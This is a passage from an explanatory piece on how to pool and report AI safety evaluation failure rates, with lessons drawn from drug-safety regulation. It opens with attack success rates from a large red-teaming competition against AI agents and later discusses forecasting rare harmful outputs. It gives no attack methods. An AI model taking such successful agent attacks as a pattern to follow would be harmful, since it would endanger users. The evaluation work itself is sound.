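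Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, using up to nine from each combination of model and scenario. This time 45% succeeded against Gemini and 2.5% against Opus 4.5, and two other models had higher rates than Gemini. These rates cover only attacks that had already worked against at least one model, whereas the first set also counted every failed attempt.

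CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* warns against treating the competition's absolute attack success rates as measures of security in real use. It also calls them an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Calling them an upper bound is too reassuring, because the average includes more than 260,000 failed attempts, many of them presumably by people who were still learning. A skilled attacker with a proven template could do much better. The ranking of models is more reliable, since most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The paper suggests using such comparisons to choose between models, which is reasonable.

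### Weighting by severity

Averages also give all failures equal weight, however serious they are. Suppose that a failed desktop task costs a customer $50 to fix and a failed browsing task $20, but a failed file task costs $5,000 because it usually destroys work. In 1,000 tasks on the 40/30/30 mix, Model A would fail an average of 15 desktop tasks, 3 browsing tasks and 0.4 file tasks. Its expected cost is $750 + $60 + $2,000 = $2,810, against $1,648 for Model B. File tasks have the lowest failure rate and account for only 2% of Model A's failures, but they account for 71% of its expected cost. Switching off desktop control would bring both models within the 1% limit but remove only about a quarter of Model A's expected cost.

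For each pathway, the calculation multiplies the share of use, the failure rate and the average harm per failure, then adds up the results across pathways. Few published tests report the average harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A scale from 1 to 5 isn't enough, because a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. For their own trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert four clinical levels into weights, which were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

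The first number can matter even more than the third. Yu and colleagues multiplied Claude 3 Haiku's failure rates by how common each type of request was in WildChat. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But the sexual requests were more than a hundred times as common, so the weighted rates are about 0.001% and 0.9% of all queries. The published table gives 0.12% for sexual content and 1.15% for violence and extremism, but multiplying the table's own inputs gives 0.9% and 0.15%, which reverses their order. The weighted rates assume that the benchmark's requests are as hard to handle as real ones, which is doubtful.

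Weighting by total use can also turn a safety measure into a measure of popularity. In the mental-health trial, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts was 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimate assumed that ChatGPT reached 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%. A health agency deciding which company to call first could use the 14-fold figure, but a school choosing a chatbot should ignore it.

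### When the deployment mix is uncertain

Before launch, the 40/30/30 mix is only an estimate, and its least certain part is the share of desktop control. The evaluators can vary that share, keeping files and browsing in a four-to-three ratio, to show how much the overall failure rate depends on it.

| Desktop share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94% | 0.73% |
| 20% | 1.39% | 1.10% |
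| 30% | 1.84% | 1.46% |
| 40% | 2.29% | 1.82% |

Model A stays within the limit only if desktop control makes up less than about 11% of use, and Model B only if it makes up less than about 17%. These break-even points may help the committee more than the range does, since its members might be confident that desktop use will exceed 17% even if they can't forecast it more precisely. Model B has the lower rate in every row, so it ranks ahead of Model A even though their ranges overlap. If several shares are uncertain, the evaluators need to calculate rates only for the most extreme plausible mixes, since every other plausible mix gives a rate in between.

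An untested pathway widens the range much more. If email made up 10% of use and nobody had tested it, the tested pathways would contribute 1.66 points to Model A's overall rate and email could add anything from 0 to 10. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds and multiplying them by a safety margin, as engineers do. That could work for tests that resemble ordinary use. But hard prompts can produce failure rates far above the real ones, as they did for hate in GPT-5.4, and multiplying those rates would increase the error.

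The mix will also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that. They now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations. If customers liked Model B's desktop control and its share grew from 30% to 45%, with 30% for files and 25% for browsing, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.46% to about 2% without any change in the model. Kitagawa's method would attribute the whole increase to the mix. Customers would still see more failures, but the developer would know not to look for a fault in the latest update.

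## Reporting pathways with few tests or no failures

The main argument for pooling results is that splitting them leaves few tasks in each pathway. Model A's overall failure rate is based on 10,000 tasks, but its desktop rate is based on 500 and its Spanish desktop rate on 100. With so few tasks, a difference between two pathways' rates could easily be due to chance.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the observed failure rate. If the true rate were at the upper end of a 95% interval, the tests would produce as few failures as observed, or fewer, only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, they would produce as many as observed, or more, only 2.5% of the time.

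| Pathway | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | 8 of 8,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% to 0.20% |
| Web browsing | 15 of 1,500 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Desktop control | 25 of 500 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.3% |
| All tasks | 48 of 10,000 | 0.48% | 0.35% to 0.64% |

The desktop interval is the widest, but all of it lies above the committee's 1% limit, so 500 tests were enough to decide. Web browsing had three times as many tests and is still undecided because its rate is close to the limit. The pooled interval is narrow, but it applies only to this mix of tests.

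The evaluators could also have moved 2,500 tests from files to web browsing. At the same failure rates, the web interval would have narrowed to about 0.7% to 1.4%, and files would still have been far below the limit. The pooled rate would have risen to 0.7%, however, so a team judged on that rate has a reason not to move the tests.

### Pathways with no failures

Suppose the evaluators add 50 email tasks and Model A completes all of them safely. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could be well above that. As with repeated attack attempts, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

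(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 tests with no failures, it gives 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%), so email could be riskier than desktop control appears to be.

The same equation gives the number of tests needed to support a claim. A claim can still be supported after one or two failures, but it takes more tests.

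| Failures seen | Tests to support "under 1%" | Tests to support "under 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |

To support a claim that the failure rate for email alone is under 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need three times as many tests as Model A's whole evaluation. They also need to fix the number of tests in advance. If they keep adding tests after each failure until the upper bound on the failure rate drops below the limit, the chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit rises above 5%.

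A test that allows no failures will often fail models that are well within the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. With about 1,950 tests and up to 12 failures allowed, it would have about an 80% chance of passing, while a model at the limit would still have less than a 5% chance. This kind of calculation is called a power analysis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators choose the number of test items and trials by balancing statistical power against cost. However, the guide mostly covers capability tests. It excludes red-teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which produce most of the failure rates in a safety report.

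### Repeated runs of one prompt

The rule of three assumes independent tests, and running the same prompt ten times doesn't produce ten independent tests. If the 50 clean email tests were five prompts with ten runs each, and a prompt that is safe once is nearly always safe, the evaluators have learned little more than they would from five tests. The upper bound for five clean tests is 45%. The right upper bound for the 50 tests is between 5.8% and 45%, depending on how similar each prompt's results are across runs.

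When there are some failures, evaluators can correct for this with clustered standard errors. (A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way.) Suppose Model A's 500 desktop tests were 50 prompts with ten runs each. Two prompts failed every time, one failed five times and the rest never failed, for 25 failures in all. The ordinary formula treats every run as separate and gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. The clustered formula first adds up how far each prompt's ten runs were from the average, then squares those totals, so runs that went wrong together count for more:

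standard error = √(sum over prompts of (failures − expected failures)²) ÷ total runs

At the average rate of 5%, each prompt should have 0.5 failures. The sum is therefore 2 × 9.5² + 4.5² + 47 × 0.5² = 212.5, and the standard error is √212.5 ÷ 500, or 2.9 points. That is three times the ordinary figure. The interval now runs from below zero to almost 11%, and the test no longer shows that desktop control exceeds the limit. (An interval that includes negative rates is also a sign that three failing prompts are too few for this formula to work well.)

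A threefold difference is plausible. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing evaluations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators usually publish. It credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with deriving the statistics for language-model tests. The clustered formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures, so it doesn't help in that case. Evaluators should then state the number of different prompts as well as the number of runs.

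Whether repeats are useful depends on what the committee wants to know. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published guidance on this, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Running Model A's 50 prompts many more times would give a very precise failure rate for those prompts. But customers will bring other tasks, and the evaluators need more prompts to estimate the failure rate on those. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, says that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

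### Comparing many pathways

Suppose a committee compares two equally safe models on 20 pathways, all named in advance, and treats any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time as a real difference. If the pathways are independent, the committee has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a result counts as a real difference only if it would occur by chance less than 0.25% of the time.

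Whether a safety limit needs the correction depends on the decision. If the committee will release the model only when all 20 pathways pass, it can test each at the ordinary standard, because a model with a bad pathway has at most a 5% chance of being released. But if it will switch off the pathways that fail and release the rest, each bad pathway has a separate chance of passing. To keep the chance that any bad pathway passes below 5%, each pathway would need 597 clean tests instead of 299.

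The all-or-nothing rule has a different drawback. A model that failed 0.1% of the time in every pathway would have a 74% chance of passing each 299-test check, but only a 0.25% chance of passing all 20. The committee would almost always reject a model whose failure rate was a tenth of the limit. Larger tests that allow a few failures avoid this problem.

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models gave better answers when told about the user's current state, such as how focused or tired the person was. People checked 360 cases for serious safety failures and found 13 (3.6%), which is about as few as a committee is likely to see.

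| Model | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 of 90 | 8.9% | 3.9% to 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 90 | 3.3% | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 90 | 2.2% | 0.3% to 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0% to 4.0% |

The pooled rate hides the fact that one model had most of the failures. If all four models were equally safe, the chance that any one of them would have at least eight of the 13 failures is about 2%, so DeepSeek's result is probably not just luck. But that calculation treats all the cases as independent, and the whole study used only 30 scenarios, so each model's 90 cases must include repeats. GPT's clean record allows a rate of up to 4.0%. (The rule of three would give 3.3%. The table's intervals allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes the bound about 3.7/n.)

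A second split of the same cases is much weaker evidence. The models had 6 failures in 72 cases when they received both a description of the user's state and instructions for adapting to it, and 1 in 72 when they received neither. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 12% of the time. After correcting for the other safety comparisons, the figure is 58%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a failure rate 0.6 percentage points lower with the description and instructions to one 15.7 points higher.

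Arroyo Gallego and colleagues therefore don't claim that the instructions are either dangerous or safe. A company thinking of adding such instructions to a health chatbot shouldn't read "not significant" as reassurance, since the data are compatible with a large increase in failures. If the true rates were the observed 8.3% and 1.4%, a study with roughly 150 to 175 cases in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study would be cheap, since it would need little more than twice as many cases as they had.

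### Partial pooling

Evaluators don't have to choose between a separate rate for each pathway and one rate for everything. A hierarchical model assumes that the pathways' true rates differ but cluster around a common average, and it pulls each estimate towards that average. Pathways with few tests move the most. A simple version adds K imaginary tests at the average rate to each pathway's real ones:

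estimate = (failures + K × average rate) ÷ (tests + K)

Suppose Model A's 500 desktop tasks were in four languages. The average rate is 5%, and K is set at 100 for illustration.

| Language | Failures | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 of 340 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 20 of 100 | 20% | 12.5% |
| French | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Portuguese | 0 of 20 | 0% | 4.2% |

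The Portuguese estimate is an improvement. 20 tests without a failure are too few to show that the model never fails in Portuguese, and using the rule of three alone, we could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 15%.

The partially pooled estimate for Spanish is less accurate than the raw rate. Spanish is a real outlier, because a true rate of 5% would produce 20 or more failures in 100 tasks only about once in 10 million times, yet partial pooling cuts its estimated rate by more than a third. If Spanish had 4 failures in 20 tasks instead, the observed rate would still be 20%, but the estimate would be 7.5%, not far above average. That larger reduction would be reasonable, because a language with a true rate of 5% would have four or more failures in 20 tasks 1.6% of the time, and this could happen in any of the four languages.

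In practice the model estimates K from the data. K is small if the pathways vary a lot, so each estimate stays close to that pathway's own rate. If nearly all the pathways are alike, K is large, and the estimate for a single dangerous pathway among many safe ones is pulled hardest toward the overall average. Partial pooling is therefore best when there is no reason to expect a particular pathway to differ. The report should always print the raw counts beside the estimates so readers can spot a pathway like Spanish.

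Hierarchical models can also reveal outliers. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* applies them, among other methods, to image-recognition tasks and finds an AI model that dominates certain types of task despite performing poorly overall.

The NIST guidance recommends a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The method relies on more assumptions, though NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them.

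The method also separates two kinds of inconsistency that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. The models tended to get a given table problem consistently right or wrong, but were more likely to get the same logic puzzle right on one run and wrong on the next. If these were safety failures, a developer could find and fix the bad cases among the table problems, but would have more trouble predicting failures on the logic puzzles.

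NIST presents all this as an optional addition to evaluators' tools. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST opened a companion draft for comment. The draft, also voluntary, covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests.

### A safety setting that did not carry over

Pooling can also go wrong when developers use it to tune a safeguard. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three language models debate a multiple-choice question, then either act on their answer or pass the question to a person. The user sets a budget, the largest acceptable share of questions on which the system acts and is wrong. The system acts only if it was reliable on past questions where the debate looked similar.

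Wang and colleagues had a good reason to pool past questions across subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers eight subjects in their version, they cut the number of past questions from 5,319 to 1,329. The share of questions on which the system was confident enough to act fell from 26.8% to 0.1%. Splitting the past questions by subject would have had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues set each benchmark's budget as a multiple of the models' error rate, and chose the multiple using pooled data. On MMLU-Pro as a whole, the system used about 12% of its budget. When they applied the same multiple to each subject's own error rate, the system used 25% of the budget for law. On BIG-Bench Hard, it used 9% overall but 24% to 28% on three of the ten subtasks. No subgroup went over its budget, but they conclude that safety under the pooled setting doesn't automatically transfer to each subgroup.

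Staying within budget means little here, because subjects with more errors got larger budgets. Law's budget was 80% of all its questions, and one subtask's was 119%, so no system could exceed it. The system acted wrongly on about 20% of all law questions, compared with 4.4% of all MMLU-Pro questions. On the three subtasks, the figure was 19% to 29% of all questions, compared with 3.0% overall.

The multiple seems to have failed, rather than pooling itself. Another check split the pooled system's results by subject, and the answers it acted on were 91.5% to 96.8% accurate in every MMLU-Pro subject. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a separate multiple for each subgroup or giving the system more information about each debate. Separate multiples would leave less data for each group, so the system would pass more questions to people.

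### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even 30,000 tests without a failure provide little evidence about a model that will answer billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating each query's probability of causing a failure, since a model may refuse a dangerous request on one run and answer it on another. Evaluators can estimate this probability by running the query many times or, for a specific output, by reading it directly from the model.

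Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst probability grows predictably as the number of queries increases. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. In their model, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln(p) by the same fraction, where p is the probability for the riskiest query. Here is an invented case in which that fraction is two thirds:

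| Number of queries | −ln(p) | Riskiest query's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.6 | 2.9% |

An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures, and would have no warning that a much worse query was likely to turn up in use.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones. Underestimates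 are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every query is run once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new uses for it. Their largest simulated deployments had hundreds of thousands of queries, so extrapolation to billions is untested. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a committee with a fixed limit, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The method is more useful for deciding where to search for failures. In another experiment, it predicted which of two models would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget with 63% accuracy overall, and 79% when the true probabilities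 differed by more than a factor of 100.

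## How drug-safety regulators choose denominators

Drug regulators have dealt for decades with harms too rare to appear in tests. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2005 guidance for manufacturers, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, clinical trials are almost always impractical for detecting harms rarer than about 1 in 2,000 or 3,000. Large vaccine trials might detect harms as rare as 1 in 10,000. Regulators look for rarer harms after approval through pharmacovigilance, the work of detecting, understanding and preventing harm from medicines in use.

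Much drug-safety monitoring relies on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect that a medicine has hurt someone. According to FDA slides, the agency's database contains about 24 million reports, going back to 1969. Like AI incident counts, these reports provide a numerator without a denominator, because nobody files a report when a patient takes a medicine without harm. The numerator is also incomplete, because many harms go unreported.

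### Reporting rates

The usual remedy is to estimate exposure from other data. Suppose that in one year a regulator receives 60 US reports of liver failure in people taking drug X. Pharmacies dispensed 2 million prescriptions to 400,000 patients, who took the drug for an average of six months each, a total of 200,000 patient-years. (One patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each.) The reporting rate is 30 per million prescriptions, 150 per million patients or 300 per million patient-years.

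The FDA prefers patients or patient-time as the denominator. It accepts prescriptions or kilograms sold only when nobody can estimate the number of patients, and asks manufacturers to explain their choice. Even a good estimate of national use may include people who took too little of the drug to be at risk, and may not show which illness they took it for.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, included exposure in the periodic safety reports that manufacturers file. FDAnews' *ICH Updates Safety Guideline With Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Reports* (2012) described a draft rule under which manufacturers would estimate exposure separately for the latest period and for the drug's whole time on the market, and justify any failure to estimate the number of patients. If a drug became much more dangerous in its eleventh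 year after ten years of safe use, for instance through a manufacturing fault, the cumulative rate of harm would barely move.

Regulators also compare the reporting rate with the background rate, which is how often the same illness occurs in similar people who don't take the drug. If the background rate of liver failure were 100 cases per million person-years, drug X's reporting rate of 300 would be worrying, because under-reporting normally makes the reporting rate lower than the true rate. A reporting rate of 50 wouldn't rule out a problem, because if doctors reported one case in ten, the true rate would be 500.

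In guidance for its reviewers, FDA (2024) calls these figures "reporting ratios" and treats them as a source of context and hypotheses. The reports and usage estimates come from different sources, so reviewers should check that both cover the same dates, illnesses and care settings. FDA has been less consistent about comparing drugs. In its 2005 guidance, it called such comparisons potentially valuable but advised viewing them with "extreme caution", while in a 2014 note to users of the database, it ruled them out altogether. The stricter rule is better for people who will see only the two numbers.

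### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis is another approach, and it doesn't require exposure data. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the corresponding share for all other drugs.

| | Reports of liver failure | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 60 | 1,940 |
| All other drugs | 10,000 | 990,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is (60 ÷ 1,940) ÷ (10,000 ÷ 990,000), or about 3.1, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 4.0. Liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about drug X, so somebody should read the 60 liver-failure reports.

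The method's weakness is that its denominator is other complaints. Suppose a television programme about drug X prompts 4,000 people to report headaches. The drug now has 60 reports of liver failure and 5,940 others, so the ratio falls to 1. The signal disappears, although just as many patients have liver failure as before. A drug with few other side effects can also look bad because its denominator is small.

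The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) covers how to use these ratios. The choice of formula matters less than the threshold for investigating. A low threshold gives reviewers too many false alarms, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real harms. The guideline favours using the lower end of the confidence interval (2.4 for drug X) together with a minimum number of reports. It warns that requiring a lower end above 1 could miss harms that a drug makes only slightly more common.

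The guideline also covers pooling. In large international databases, calculating a separate ratio for each subgroup found more real harms, with fewer false alarms, than calculating one ratio for the whole database. It also did better than an adjusted average of the subgroup ratios. Age and region were among the most useful ways to divide the reports. In small databases the gain may disappear, because some subgroups have hardly any reports.

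| Measure | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reports | That a harm may exist, sometimes from one well-documented case | How common the harm is |
| Reporting rate | Whether reports seem high for the amount of use | The true rate, or a firm ranking of drugs |
| Reporting odds ratio | Which drug and harm to investigate next | The risk to a patient, or proof of cause |
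| Rate from a study that follows patients | The risk per patient or patient-year | Proof of cause, if the patients differ in other ways |

Regulators ultimately want studies of the kind in the last row. FDA can draw on insurance claims and electronic health records for such studies through its Sentinel programme. In March 2026 it issued an ICH guideline on how to plan and report them, *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies*.

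### Patients, doses and patient-years

Researchers running a clinical trial know who took which drug, but they still have to choose a unit of exposure for the denominator. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a new drug and 1,000 people an older one. Patients on the older drug tend to stop taking it early, so researchers follow them for an average of one year, compared with two years for patients on the new drug.

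| | New drug | Older drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patient-years | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Doses | 24,000 (monthly) | 365,000 (daily) |
| Heart attacks | 30 | 20 |
| Per 100 patients | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Per 100 patient-years | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Per 1,000 doses | 1.25 | 0.05 |

The new drug looks 50% worse by patient, 25% better by patient-year and more than 20 times worse by dose. The dose figures are useless here because one injection does the work of a month of pills. (Doses suit vaccines better, since each injection is a separate event with its own short period of risk.)

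FDA guidance on assessing risk before approval recommends patient-time when patients took the drug for different lengths of time, and warns that unequal dropout can make per-patient rates misleading. Using patient-time here would favour the new drug, but a rate per patient-year assumes constant risk. If all 50 heart attacks happened in the first month of treatment, before anyone dropped out, the extra year of follow-up would only add time without heart attacks to the new drug's denominator. The per-patient comparison would then correctly show that the new drug was worse. When risk changes over time, the guidance suggests methods that use the date of each event.

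Those methods depend on why patients left. Suppose 100 people start a treatment, nobody has a stroke in the first year, and 50 leave the trial at the end of that year. Of the 50 who remain, 10 have a stroke in the second year. If the 50 who left had moved away and were as prone to strokes as those who stayed, the best estimate of the two-year risk is 10 in 50, or 20%. If they died of something else, the risk is 10 in 100, or 10%, because dead patients can't have strokes. Statisticians call such deaths competing events.

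Dividing by everyone who started gives 10% whether the people who left died or moved away. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for survival data, gives 20% in both cases if the analyst treats deaths like any other departure. The Aalen–Johansen method handles both kinds of departure correctly by keeping the dead in the denominator and removing those who moved away.

In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2024), Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues used 186 types of harm from 17 trials to measure how much the choice of estimation method matters. Their benchmark was the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Simple per-patient rates differed from it by less than 5% on average but were sometimes only a third as high. Kaplan–Meier estimates were about 1.2 times the benchmark on average and up to five times as high.

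The differences also changed comparisons between treatments. Rufibach and colleagues sorted each comparison into four grades, from no effect to a major one, using thresholds adapted from the body that assesses new drugs in Germany. The grade differed from the benchmark's in 17 of 156 comparisons using simple per-patient rates and in 40 of 155 using Kaplan–Meier. In eight of those 40, Kaplan–Meier showed no effect where the benchmark showed a major one.

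All six safety guidelines that Rufibach and colleagues checked mention that patients' follow-up times vary, but none mentions competing events. Most safety reports still use the simple per-patient rate. That rate was close to the benchmark on average in these trials, so using it is less harmful than it sounds, but readers can't tell from the rate alone whether a given trial is an exception.

### Adding up the rosiglitazone trials

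In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. *Simpson's paradox visualized* (Rücker and Schumacher, 2008) shows that the result reverses if the patients are simply added up across trials. Heart attacks occurred in 86 of 15,556 people on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 of 12,277 in the comparison groups (0.59%), so the drug appears to lower the odds by 6%.

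Each trial assigned its patients at random, but that makes groups comparable only within the same trial. Many of the trials had far more patients on rosiglitazone than in the comparison group, partly because Nissen and Wolski had merged several rosiglitazone groups into one. Many of those trials were also short, so few people in them had heart attacks. Two invented trials are enough to reproduce the effect.

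| | Drug | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long trial | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Short trial | 6 of 3,000 (0.2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Added together | 18 of 4,000 (0.45%) | 11 of 2,000 (0.55%) |

The drug does worse in both trials but better in the total, which is Simpson's paradox. This happens because three quarters of its patients were in the short trial, which ended before many heart attacks could occur. The real data are a milder case, since rosiglitazone didn't do worse in every trial.

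The proper analysis compares patients within each trial and then averages the results. For rosiglitazone, Rücker and Schumacher cite a re-analysis in which several reasonable methods gave estimated increases in the odds of 26% to 36%, mostly without statistical significance. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, also re-examined the trials because results based on so few events can depend heavily on the method. The crude total wrongly suggested a benefit, but the original estimate of 43% was less certain than it looked.

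In 2010, after more evidence came in, EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone and FDA severely restricted it. FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, when a re-examination of one large trial found no increase in heart attacks. A regulator who saw only the crude total in 2007 would have had no reason to look further.

Rücker and Schumacher also checked 157 other meta-analyses and found that crude pooling reversed the result in nine of them (5.7%). None of the nine had a statistically significant effect to begin with. Reversals strong enough to mislead a regulator therefore seem rare among drug trials, most of which have groups of similar size.

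FDA advises companies to pool only trials with similar designs, patients and ways of detecting harm. Companies should normally leave out brief early trials, which can make a risk look smaller by adding people who had little chance of being harmed. If results for a particular harm differ greatly between trials, the company should show the range instead of one pooled figure. FDA also calls for careful review of any pooled analysis that weakens a sign of harm found in a single trial.

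### The AstraZeneca vaccine

In spring 2021, regulators found that AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine could cause unusual blood clots with low platelets. EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* put the risk at 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults of all ages. In the UK, JCVI (2021), the government's vaccination committee, advised on April 7 that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine.

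*Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), a set of charts dated the same day, gives the figures by age. The low-exposure column below appeared in The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). All figures are per 100,000 people, and the benefits cover 16 weeks. The bottom row is a simple average of the five age groups.

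| Age | Serious harms from the vaccine | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low exposure | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

The low-exposure column assumes an incidence of 2 per 10,000, roughly the UK's situation in March. At that level, the vaccine prevented 11 admissions on average for each serious harm, but for people in their twenties, the harms slightly outnumbered the admissions prevented. At the peak of the winter wave, the vaccine would have been clearly worthwhile for them too. If benefits rise in proportion to infections, the break-even incidence was about 3 per 10,000 for people in their twenties and 0.6 per 10,000 for people in their thirties.

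In May, the UK extended its preference for other vaccines to people aged 30 to 39, although the vaccine's benefits outweighed its harms for them by more than three to one in the March figures. The government cited falling infections and the availability of other vaccines, and the advice applied only if waiting for one caused no substantial delay. The Australian advisory group ATAGI preferred Pfizer's vaccine for everyone under 50.

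EMA and the UK disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because they were making different decisions. EMA was deciding whether the vaccine should stay on the market across the EU, including in countries with many infections and few alternatives. The UK's JCVI was deciding which vaccine to offer a particular person in a country that had several vaccines. EMA's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) also broke down the benefits by age and infection rate to help national authorities make their own decisions.

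The age-specific rates came from very few cases, and JCVI described them as highly uncertain. The UK's estimates fell steadily with age, while in EMA's data the risk was highest for people in their forties, at 2.1 per 100,000. JCVI could act on this weak evidence because switching vaccines had little downside for healthy young adults.

### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

By June 11, 2021, Americans had received about 296 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and the national reporting system had 1,226 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. That is about 4 reports per million doses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then counted cases within a week of the second dose and grouped them by age and sex.

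| Group | Reported cases per million second doses |
|---|---|
| Women aged 30 and over | 1.0 |
| Men aged 30 and over | 2.4 |
| Females aged 12–29 | 4.2 |
| Males aged 12–29 | 40.6 |
| Males aged 12–17 | 62.8 |

The rate for teenage boys is about 15 times the pooled rate. Pooling both doses also understated the risk after the second dose, which most cases followed. These are still reporting rates, but their denominator is much better than the ones available for most drugs, because vaccinators record each dose.

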